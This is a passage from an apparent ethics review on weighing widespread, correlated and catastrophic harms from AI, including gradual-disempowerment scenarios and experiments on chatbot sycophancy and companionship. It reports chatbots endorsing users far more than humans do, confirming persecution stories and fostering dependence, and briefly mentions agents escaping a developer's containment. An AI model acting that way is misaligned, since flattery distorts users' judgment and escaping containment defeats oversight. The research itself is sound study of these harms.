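A threshold would greatly change a full aggregationist's calculations. If society had begun with 13 units of slack instead of 12, the total harm by year 20 would have been 2,670 units, not 5,220. So a year of faults that did 10 units of visible harm also did 2,550 units of later harm by using up one unit of slack. Limited aggregationists would have to reconsider too. A user's wasted minutes still count for nothing against a death, but if the fault that wasted them also helps to cause a collapse, the claims of the people who would die in it count in full. Parfit's Harmless Torturers would then be a better comparison than McMahan's Inflictors, because many imperceptible contributions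 would fall on the same victims.

### Do people adapt?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that makes them better. People usually resist when a technology ruins their lives. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also doubts that every society would decline in the same way and at the same speed, since the European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States.

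In the threshold model, people adapt by restoring slack. If they rebuild one unit a year, the faults never exhaust it and the harm stays at 10 a year indefinitely. The dispute is therefore about whether faults use up slack faster than people restore it, and leaving repair out of the model assumes that they do.

Jedlička slightly overstates his case against Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk allows for local recoveries and who argues that the capacity for self-correction weakens as damage builds up. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to resist, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, that countries which held back would fall behind, and that AI-run security forces could make protest ineffective. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since only societies that corrected their past mistakes are still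 here to take comfort from having done so. He also expects that the conflict over AI could be violent, so resistance might prevent gradual disempowerment but cause serious harm itself. His objection is strong against the claim that the decline is inevitable but much weaker against the claim that it could happen.

### Long chains and ordinary nuisances

The causal chains are long, and researchers have tested few of the links. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sketches one in which AI becomes more capable and widely used, and people lose their jobs and cannot afford to survive. Any link could fail. Bales notes that AI might create new work for people, and a government might support those who lost their jobs. If a chain has five links, and each has a 70 percent chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 17 percent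 chance of holding.

A defender can answer that there are many chains and only one has to end in catastrophe. But Bales deliberately sets aside the ways AI could reduce harm, and grants that interactions can also help, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. Leaving out those benefits is a sensible way to explore how things might go wrong, but we cannot use it to estimate how likely that is.

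Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but societies recovered from it, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent. She also responds to the complaint that her model is too complex to be useful, arguing that its complexity is realistic and should lead people to monitor for thresholds. But she does not say where the thresholds are, so nobody could monitor for them yet.

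Another worry is that almost any nuisance could count as a path to catastrophe, and giving every fault the highest priority doesn't help in choosing between them. For example, slow websites would count as a threat to civilization if they made people impatient and impatient citizens made worse decisions. A developer could use the same reasoning to claim that its product's small conveniences will add up to saving humanity.

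Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. The four mechanisms suggest narrowing these risks down by asking whether a fault damages people's ability to notice and correct other faults. An assistant that wastes a minute of each user's time probably doesn't, but one that teaches people to distrust anyone who disagrees with them might, even if each user felt this was a smaller loss than the minute.

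Li and colleagues are more cautious than many others in this debate. They do not rank accumulative risks above existential ones, call the two equally severe, or ask developers to prove that a system has no long-term harms before releasing it. They do not assume that repeated use is harmful, and point out that it can help people learn or feel less lonely. They offer their tightening feedback loop as a hypothesis, and concede that the studies they cite do not establish their full example, in which flattery encourages a user to disclose secrets that an assistant later exploits. Their thesis that harms which are hard to see may still be serious is surely right, but it is far from enough to show that chatbot flattery could lead to a catastrophe.

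### What would count as evidence

Because the yearly total of harm reveals so little, better evidence would have to come from the mechanisms themselves.

| Mechanism | Evidence for accumulation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition in one user | In long randomized experiments, each extra month of use does more harm than the last | The effects level off, or fade when people stop |
| Shared errors | The same people lose out at many organizations that use one model | People whom one organization fails can still find help at others |
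| Interaction between harms | Societies take longer to recover from one failure when another harm is worse | Recovery takes about as long either way |
| Lost judgment | People who rely on AI become worse at catching its errors unaided | Their skills hold up, or other people catch the errors |

Kulveit and colleagues propose wider indicators, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the complexity of new laws. Rising figures would show that people were handing over more control, but not that they had lost the ability to take it back. A better test of that ability would be whether people still withdraw AI systems that serve them poorly. If hospitals, courts and companies did so regularly, and as quickly in 2030 as in 2026, that would be substantial evidence against gradual disempowerment. A sudden rise in total harm would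 be weaker evidence for a threshold than it might appear, because a jump in the number of users could cause the same rise.

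## Scattered deaths, single disasters and small risks to each person

Users of a sycophantic chatbot lose a little time, and each also runs a slight risk of death. People who agree about adding up harms can still disagree about how to count such a risk, and about whether it matters if the deaths would happen separately or all at once.

Two hypothetical cases differ only in how the risks to different people are correlated. In case A, a billion people each face an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. In case B, there is a one-in-a-million chance that all billion people die together. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, 1,000. The death toll in B will almost certainly be zero, while the toll in A will almost certainly be close to 1,000, since its standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is about 32.

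Real risks from a single AI system probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If $N$ people each face a risk $p$, and the correlation between any two people's risks is $r$, the standard deviation of the death toll is

$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)\,(1+(N-1)r)}$$

This gives the 32 of case A with no correlation and the million of case B with perfect correlation. A correlation of only one in a million already raises the result from 32 to about 1,000. All users of a chatbot depend on one model, so an update that makes it more dangerous for one of them may well make it more dangerous for others. A developer could therefore know each user's risk exactly and still have little idea how much harm a bad year would bring.

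### Claims before and after the fact

Expected harm depends only on the average toll, so it can't distinguish A from B. Among views that start from individuals' claims, ex ante views base a person's claim on the risk she faces beforehand, while ex post views base it on the harm that someone ends up suffering.

On an ex ante view, both cases contain only a billion tiny claims. For someone with forty years left to live, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens expected life by about 21 minutes. If her claim to avoid that risk is only as strong as a claim to 21 more minutes of life, Voorhoeve's procedure would ignore it when someone else faces certain death. A rescuer who could either remove the risk in A or save one named person would then have to save the named person and let about 1,000 others die.

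On an ex post view, those deaths count. Nobody knows who the victims in A will be, but there will be about 1,000 of them, and each will lose as much as the named person would.

That seems a strong reason to prefer the ex post view, but the view creates a problem for anyone who, like Scanlon, compares complaints one at a time. Suppose a vaccine would spare each of a billion people a month of painful illness, but gives each an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal reaction. Nearly everyone would have good reason to take it. Yet about 1,000 people will die, and each of them has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would be ill for a month without the vaccine. So comparing complaints ex post appears to rule out the vaccine, as well as air travel and most roads.

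The philosopher Johann Frick (2015) defends an ex ante version of Scanlon's contractualism in *Contractualism and social risk*. On this view, we can justify the vaccine to every recipient because it improved her own prospects when she took it. The number of deaths still matters because, in a population of fixed size, a vaccine that kills fewer people gives each recipient a lower risk. Each recipient therefore has her own reason to prefer it, and nobody has to add up different people's claims.

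An ex ante justification could also permit far too much. A lottery might pick one person in a million for lethal medical experiments whose results protect everyone else from a common disease. This might improve everybody's prospects, but that would hardly justify killing the person picked. Frick answers with a decomposition test, which roughly requires every action in a procedure to be justifiable when someone performs it. The lottery fails because the experimenters could not justify the last step to its victim. The vaccine passes because no step involves harming someone the doctors already know will die.

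Under this test, a chatbot company might defend a product at launch by pointing to the tiny risk to each user, but it could not use that defense with a user whose messages had since made it obvious that she was in danger.

### Named and unnamed victims

The main objection to ex ante views is that they favor identified victims over statistical ones, who will certainly be harmed but whom nobody can yet name. Suppose someone discovers a list of the thousand people who will die in A. The discovery adds no deaths, but on an ex ante view it raises a thousand claims from almost nothing to full strength. An emergency that one named person had outweighed now outweighs hundreds of named people.

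It is reasonable to give some priority to people we can identify, if only because we can usually do more for them. It is much less reasonable to let one identified person outweigh a thousand certain deaths among people we can't identify. The priority could also discourage a company from examining its conversation logs, since identifying the users in danger would replace tiny claims with grave ones. An ex ante theorist can reply that the company has a duty to examine the logs. But the obvious reason for that duty is that some users will otherwise die, which is the consideration the ex ante view had discounted.

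*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices ought to receive reasonable compensation. If a chatbot's release was justified to a user because the risk to her was small, it is hard to explain on ex ante grounds why her family should have a claim against the company if the chatbot later causes her death.

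Walen (2020), in *Risks and Weak Aggregation*, proposes assessing risks ex ante where people's claims do not conflict and ex post where there is a known conflict. This would let patients accept a slightly risky vaccine without making every small risk acceptable whenever it is spread widely enough. But the choice of approach then depends on whether a conflict exists, which is much of what people disagree about when a product helps most users and kills a few of them.

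### New Yorkers and Texans

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Tomi Francis (2024) tests these views on a case closer to B. There is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. We know all of them by name. We can save the Texans or eliminate the risk to the New Yorkers, but not both.

A full aggregationist compares 800 expected deaths in New York with 100 in Texas and protects New York. An ex ante limited aggregationist would most naturally save the Texans, because each New Yorker's claim is only one ten-thousandth as strong as a claim against certain death, and so too weak to count against one.

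The New Yorkers' claims are also irrelevant on the most common ex post views, which weaken the claims in an outcome according to how improbable that outcome is. The outcome in which the New Yorkers die has only one chance in 10,000. If their risks had been independent, about 800 of them would almost certainly have died, and the same views would have counted about 800 claims at nearly full strength.

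This is the difference between A and B again, and it is awkward for a theory concerned with individuals, because no New Yorker's own prospects depend on whether her neighbors would die at the same time. The ex post theorist can find a thousand strong claims in A only by combining different people's small risks. The first victim might be Ann in one outcome and Bill in another, and neither of them faces more than a one-in-a-million risk. This seems the most natural way to understand Francis's objection that ex post views fail to respect the separateness of persons.

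His argument for saving the New Yorkers, put roughly in terms of A and B, is that we should avoid both objections. The statistical deaths in A must be able to outweigh one named person's death, or we give identified victims absurd priority. Everyone in B has the same prospects as everyone in A, so if their risks count in A, they count in B too. Small risks of death are therefore relevant when weighed against deaths that are certain, whether or not the risks are correlated. The New Yorkers' claims are then relevant, and there are enough of them to outweigh the Texans' claims eight times over.

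Francis calls his own view "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance". It relies on distinguishing three senses in which a claim can be strong, which other views conflate. The severity of the possible harm determines whether a claim can count, while its probability affects how much the claim adds. Let $s_i$ be the strength a person's claim would have if the harm were certain, and $p_i$ the probability of the harm. The relevance test given earlier for limited aggregation applies to $s_i$ alone, and a claim that passes adds $p_i \times s_i$ to its side. Each New Yorker's claim passes because it is a claim against death, and it adds one ten-thousandth as much as a Texan's. A claim to avoid a headache does not pass, even if the headache is certain.

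The views differ most clearly on whether removing the risk in A or B could matter more than saving one named person from certain death.

| View | Risk in A outweighs one certain death | Risk in B outweighs one certain death |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation of expected harm | Yes | Yes |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | No | No |
| Limited aggregation, common ex post version | Yes | No |
| Francis's combined view | Yes | Yes |

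The combined view would be far too strict if it meant that headaches never count against any chance of death, however small. It would then be wrong to cure a billion headaches with a pill that gave one person a one-in-a-billion risk of dying. A defender can use the distinction between senses of strength to argue that a tiny risk of death is grave enough to count but too slight to stop other claims from counting. This avoids the absurd result but makes the rule more complicated.

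Even someone who refuses to add up different people's claims might protect New York. Michael Otsuka points out that a policy of saving the greater expected number could be in everyone's interest beforehand. Someone who knows she is one of the 8,000,100 people in the case, but not which one, faces a risk of death of about one in 10,000 if the policy is to save the Texans and about one in 80,000 if it is to protect New York. This is a good argument for adopting a general policy in advance, but it is less convincing to someone who already knows she is one of the Texans.

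Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, resists the conclusion differently. Contractualism concerns what we can justify to actual people, so a standpoint that we know somebody will occupy should take priority over one that perhaps nobody will occupy. By this reasoning, A should take priority over B, because some people will almost certainly die in A. The Texans should likewise take priority over the New Yorkers.

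A developer who followed this reasoning would put scattered deaths among chatbot users ahead of an unlikely disaster with the same expected toll. But unlikely disasters add up too. If a society faced a thousand independent threats, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing millions of people, there would be about a 63 percent chance that at least one occurred. No single threat would have a definite victim, so each would get low priority. Zameska's distinction may explain why we feel a stronger duty to the Texans, but applying it to one threat at a time could leave a society badly unprepared.

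### Are deaths worse when they come together?

None of the views in the table gives B more weight than A. Many people nevertheless feel that a disaster is worse than the same number of scattered deaths. The economists Rheinberger and Treich call this catastrophe aversion in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017). Between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse person prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out, and so prefers A to B. Someone with the opposite preference is catastrophe accepting. Rheinberger and Treich note that standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral. At the roughly $8 million per life they report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, removing either risk would be worth $8 billion.

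The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for catastrophe aversion using an example of three environmental problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. The expected toll of each is 200 deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would do much more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200 people.

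Analysts often represent such attitudes by treating the badness of $d$ deaths as $d^{\gamma}$. If $\gamma$ is 1, twice as many deaths are twice as bad. If it is more than 1, large tolls get extra weight. For the pair of cases here,

$$\frac{\text{badness of B}}{\text{badness of A}} \approx \frac{10^{-6} \times (10^9)^{\gamma}}{(10^3)^{\gamma}} = 10^{6(\gamma - 1)}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1.1, B is about four times as bad as A, and when it is 1.5, B is a thousand times as bad. Rheinberger estimated $\gamma$ at 0.84 in a study of choices about road accidents, which would make B about a ninth as bad as A. It would be foolish to extrapolate from a few road deaths to a billion, but the calculation shows that a modest difference in $\gamma$ could decide almost any comparison between scattered harms and a disaster.

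*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) argues that there is too little justification for using any function of the number of deaths in this way, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. An accident that kills few people can rightly alarm society if it reveals a hazard that nobody had understood, while a much deadlier accident may reveal nothing new. This reasoning fits early AI failures well. The attack on Hugging Face would score zero on any formula based on deaths, but people learned something from it about how well a leading developer could contain its agents.

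### What people prefer

Surveys offer limited support for catastrophe aversion. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate from studies of choices about human lives, 13 indicate catastrophe acceptance, three indicate aversion and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67 percent of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20 percent thought the opposite.

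The results vary considerably with the question. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982) compared the certain loss of one unidentified person with an equal and independent risk to everyone in the group. In the version with 100 people, each would face a one percent risk, so the chance of two or more deaths would be about 26 percent. Of 118 people surveyed, 100 accepted the certain loss. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the study, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

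Wording also affects which risks people accept. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same average. When the results were worded as lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain result, but 78 percent chose the gamble when the same results were worded as deaths.

Rheinberger and Treich suggest several reasons why people might accept the risk of a larger disaster. They may dislike dooming particular individuals. In one of Keller and Sarin's studies, people's preferred option almost always matched the one they thought fairer. They may also be insensitive to large numbers, like the people asked about saving birds. The dislike of dooming particular individuals deserves some moral weight, but insensitivity to large numbers is a mistake. The surveys are also poor evidence about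 how a developer should regard a threat to a billion people, because the questions were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths.

Whether it is bad for people to die together may depend on who they are. The US president and vice president do not travel on the same plane, because the country could lose both leaders in one crash. The economist Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that all survive and a one-in-four chance that all die, leaving nobody in the family to mourn. Each person's risk is one in four either way. Schelling thought the family should fly together. His example makes it hard to believe that simultaneous deaths are always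 worse in themselves.

### Sharing out a risk

Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. *Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) showed that anyone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and who prefers to spread risks equally between people, must be risk prone about that number. This means preferring a gamble over death tolls to a certain toll with the same average, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

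The simplest example has two people and one expected death. If one person is doomed and the other is safe, exactly one will die. If they share the danger equally, with independent risks of one-half, there is a one-in-four chance that both die and a one-in-four chance that neither does. Sharing the risk is fairer but spreads out the possible tolls. The same happens in larger groups, because for independent risks $p_i$ the variance of the toll is

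$$\sum p_i - \sum p_i^2$$

If the expected toll is fixed, the first sum is fixed too, and the second is smallest when everyone's risk is equal.

A and B are equally fair in Keeney's sense, since everyone in both runs the same risk. They differ in ex post risk equity, which concerns the deaths that actually occur (Keeney and Winkler, 1985, *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*). A kills some people and spares others, while B treats everyone the same because either all of them die or none do. This equality consoles nobody, and a developer who preferred B because of it would be making a terrible mistake.

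Keeney's conflict matters less than it first appears when the population is very large. In A, even equal sharing produces a standard deviation of only 32 deaths, so a planner who wants to avoid catastrophes loses very little by sharing the risk equally. The large spread in B comes from correlation, whereas Keeney's theorem assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard and colleagues later found that the conflict can disappear when people's losses depend on one another.

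For AI systems, it may matter more that nobody knows how correlated the failures are. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a planner who can either fully protect two of three buildings from an earthquake or give all three a two-thirds chance of surviving. Under the first option, exactly one building collapses. Under the second, the expected number of collapses is still one, but the planner doesn't know how the failures are related, so it could be that exactly one building will always fall or that there is a one-in-three chance that all three will. They prove that, in the classic model Keeney used, making the allocation more equal is equivalent to making the total loss more ambiguous.

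Similarly, a developer that spreads a small risk evenly over its users may believe it is choosing something like A, then discover that a flaw shared by every copy of the model has made the risk more like B. A developer averse to catastrophes therefore has a reason to look for causes that could make many copies fail together before a wide release, even when it estimates that the average risk is low.

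### Deaths and the loss of a future

Much of the intuition that B is worse than A may come from harms other than the billion deaths. If a billion people died at once, hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail, and many of the survivors could die as a result. Rheinberger and Treich observe that an extreme event can destroy the courts and insurers that normally help people recover. These effects are very good reasons to fear B, but an analyst should count them as separate harms. If she adds them to the total and also gives the deaths extra weight because a disaster causes such effects, she counts the effects twice.

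B would still leave about seven billion people alive. If it were instead a one-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people on Earth die, the expected toll would be 8,000, the same as if 8,000 people were certain to die in separate accidents. But extinction would also end humanity's achievements, culture and future potential, as Coleman, Caviola and colleagues write in *How important is the end of humanity?*, and Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars depended on that further loss. That loss gives extinction a special importance even if deaths are no worse when they happen together.

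Attempts to put a price on extinction often treat the two losses as one. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner multiplied a population of 12 billion by $28 million per life to get $336 quadrillion. He chose a high value per life to reflect the horror of extinction, but the calculation counts only the people who would be killed. According to Rheinberger and Treich, others have argued that the figure is much too small.

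Expected deaths alone can make a remote risk unacceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) considers an upper limit of two in 100 million on the chance that a physics experiment would cause a global catastrophe. For one person, that risk is comparable to the chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But with about six billion people alive at the time, the same risk amounts to roughly 120 expected deaths. The paper argues that if an experiment certain to kill 120 people would be unacceptable, a risk at this limit would be too, and that anyone averse to risk should demand an even lower limit.

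People who doubt that harms can be added across persons may reject a much larger total that includes future generations. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such doubts conflict with longtermism, the view that we have compelling reason to prefer efforts to improve the very far future. A slight reduction in the chance of extinction does very little for the prospects of any one future person, so an ex ante theorist might see future people as having only tiny claims. But she would still have to decide how to weigh the risk to the eight billion people already alive. On Francis's view, a one-in-a-million risk to all of them has as much weight as 8,000 certain deaths, even without counting future people.

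## How large the widespread harms measured so far are

Most of the numbers in the comparisons so far were invented, including the hour of healthy life that each user lost to a faulty update. Since 2025, researchers have published experiments that replace some of them with measurements, mainly of the effects of sycophancy and of chatbots that act like friends. The average effects are mostly small, and for some outcomes they found none. AI developers have also estimated how many of their users are in serious distress, but those estimates do not measure how much of the distress AI systems cause.

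### How often chatbots side with users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done, and counted how often each model endorsed the person's actions. Their main result is that the models did so "49% more often" than humans, a figure that is easy to misread.

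The details of the paper suggest that the 49 percent figure is a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On 3,027 general requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the paper puts the models 48 percent higher. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the paper's chart shows gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points, which would put the average model at about 87 percent. A relative increase of 49 percent would put it at about 58 percent.

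The second set of material shows that "49% more" must be a difference in percentage points. It consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The human rate was therefore zero, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases, which cannot be expressed as a percentage increase over zero. The last set was 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as forging a signature. The models endorsed 47 percent of these, with no human rate for comparison. The headline figure is probably the average of 48, 51 and 47, which is about 49. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a bigger gap than most readers would take from "49% more".

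These rates, however, leave out many replies. For the advice requests and harmful acts, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected what the user had done, according to the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). For the median model, they counted replies to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. A model that endorsed 87 percent of those would have explicitly endorsed only about a quarter of all the requests. When the researchers tried other ways of counting the remaining replies, the models' endorsement rates were still well above those of humans.

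The Reddit result has a different weakness. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with these posters half the time. The 51 percent figure therefore shows that models often disagreed with the forum, but not, by itself, that they lean toward the user. The advice requests are better evidence of that. According to The Decoder, a Gemini model sided with only 18 percent of the posters and a Qwen model with 79 percent, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

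### The effect of one conversation

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table gives the average rating after an endorsing reply minus the average after a critical one.

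| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew things about the conflict that a chatbot could not talk them out of. But half a point on a seven-point scale is still a noticeable change after one short conversation. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

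The main difficulty is that the live-conversation experiment compared a chatbot that always took the user's side with one that always opposed it. The researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If the two chatbots moved people equally far in opposite directions, flattery would account for only about a quarter of a point of the lost willingness to repair. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often took neutral replies as mild approval.

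It is also unclear how much of the change was harmful. The researchers deliberately used real conflicts that were ambiguous, so some participants may have been right to feel less inclined to apologize. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation, before participants had a chance to repair a relationship.

In a later single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral chatbot (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). Participants who talked to a flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame is different from willingness to apologize, so these results don't contradict the *Science* paper, but they are a reason to suspect that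 part of the gap in the table came from the critical chatbot.

### Weeks of use

For someone who uses a chatbot for years, the effects of repeated use may matter more than those of one conversation. In their main trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

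People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the flattered group about 56 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The researchers found no difference in the time people spent with others. They had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

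The average is consistent with every participant losing a fifth of a point, or with about one in five losing a whole point and the rest losing nothing. A limited aggregationist would consider the second pattern somewhat more serious, although even a whole point of social satisfaction is far too small a loss to count against a death.

In the same trial, flattery narrowed by 0.37 points the gap between people's inclination to seek advice from the chatbot and their inclination to seek it from close friends and family. This change appeared early and lasted through the three weeks. Li and colleagues suspect that flattery's effects compound, and one effect did grow during the trial. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, and the increase was steeper with the flattering one. The trial was too short to show whether this would continue.

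In a longer trial of a related trait, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). For four weeks, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

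Relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional health compared with relationship-avoiding ones. The estimate was zero, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which makes even a fairly small average effect unlikely. The estimate for social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, was also close to zero.

However, people became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale, and their desire for future AI companionship rose by a similar amount. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal that dependency is forming. They estimate one additional person with this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version rather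 than a relationship-avoiding one. For relationship-seeking versions combined with emotional conversations, the estimate is one in 11. The pattern is based on people's ratings over a month, not a diagnosis, and it is unknown whether it would develop into dependency a doctor would recognize.

The topic of conversation also had a small effect. People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group had about the same emotional health as these people, and the political group had better emotional health. This is weak evidence because people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, but it suggests that the emotional conversations lacked a benefit that the political ones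 had, and did not make people worse off.

Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that participants reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, according to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show that the advice helped them, and the month-long trial gives little reason to assume that confiding in a chatbot every day makes people happier.

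*Tailored to you* also reports a newer experiment, by researchers at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Giving some of the chatbots personal information about the user made no difference to most outcomes. In two of the three groups, participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice. This fits the narrowing gap that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, but every group in the newer experiment used a chatbot, so it cannot show that talking to AI caused the change.

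### A trial that found benefits

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 college students at three US institutions to a waiting list or an app called Flourish. The app's chatbot asks students how they feel and suggests activities such as journaling or having a meaningful conversation. After six weeks, students with the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging grew. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

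Taken at face value, that improvement in mood is larger than the loss of social satisfaction in the three-week trial. There are two good reasons for caution. Students on a waiting list know they are getting no help, so some of the difference may come from the pleasure of receiving any help. Two of the authors also work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, while a third advises it and owns shares. Still, the trial makes it hard to argue that long-term use of chatbots is harmful in itself. Flourish is designed to encourage its users to connect with other people, and a chatbot designed differently might well have the opposite effect.

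### Why people choose flattery

Users tend to like chatbots that flatter them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than critical ones, and in two of the three experiments they were about 13 percent more willing to return for similar questions. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not significantly weaken its influence.

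People predictably prefer endorsement to condemnation, so a choice that includes a neutral option is more informative. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot received 54.6 percent of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. There is therefore a realistic danger that retraining a chatbot on users' ratings would make it more flattering.

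The trial of relationship-seeking AI gives some reason to doubt that people are the best judges of what is good for them, as defenders of flattering chatbots could argue. In the first conversation, participants found relationship-seeking versions more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, partly because people had warmed to the more distant versions. Ratings from a single conversation, which developers commonly use for training, would therefore have overstated how much people liked the friendlier chatbots over a month. In the three-way choice, 45 percent of people picked something other than flattery, so a developer that offers only flattery also fails a large minority of its users by their own standards.

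### Rare, severe cases

Researchers can learn very little about harms that happen to one user in 10,000 from a trial with a few hundred people in each group, so they have to look at real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could distort users' view of reality or lead them into judgments or actions that did not reflect their own values.

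The tool rated about 0.076 percent of conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. If people held 100 million similar conversations with AI systems each day, about 76,000 would be rated severe at that rate. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

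These figures count conversations that a tool rated as potentially harmful, not people whom Claude harmed. The researchers could seldom see what a user believed or did afterward, and a single troubled user could account for many of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues did find some signs of actual harm, including users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted them because the words did not feel like their own.

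Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others, which fits the experiments on preferences. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear. The models may have changed, or the kind of people who submit feedback, or how much they trust AI.

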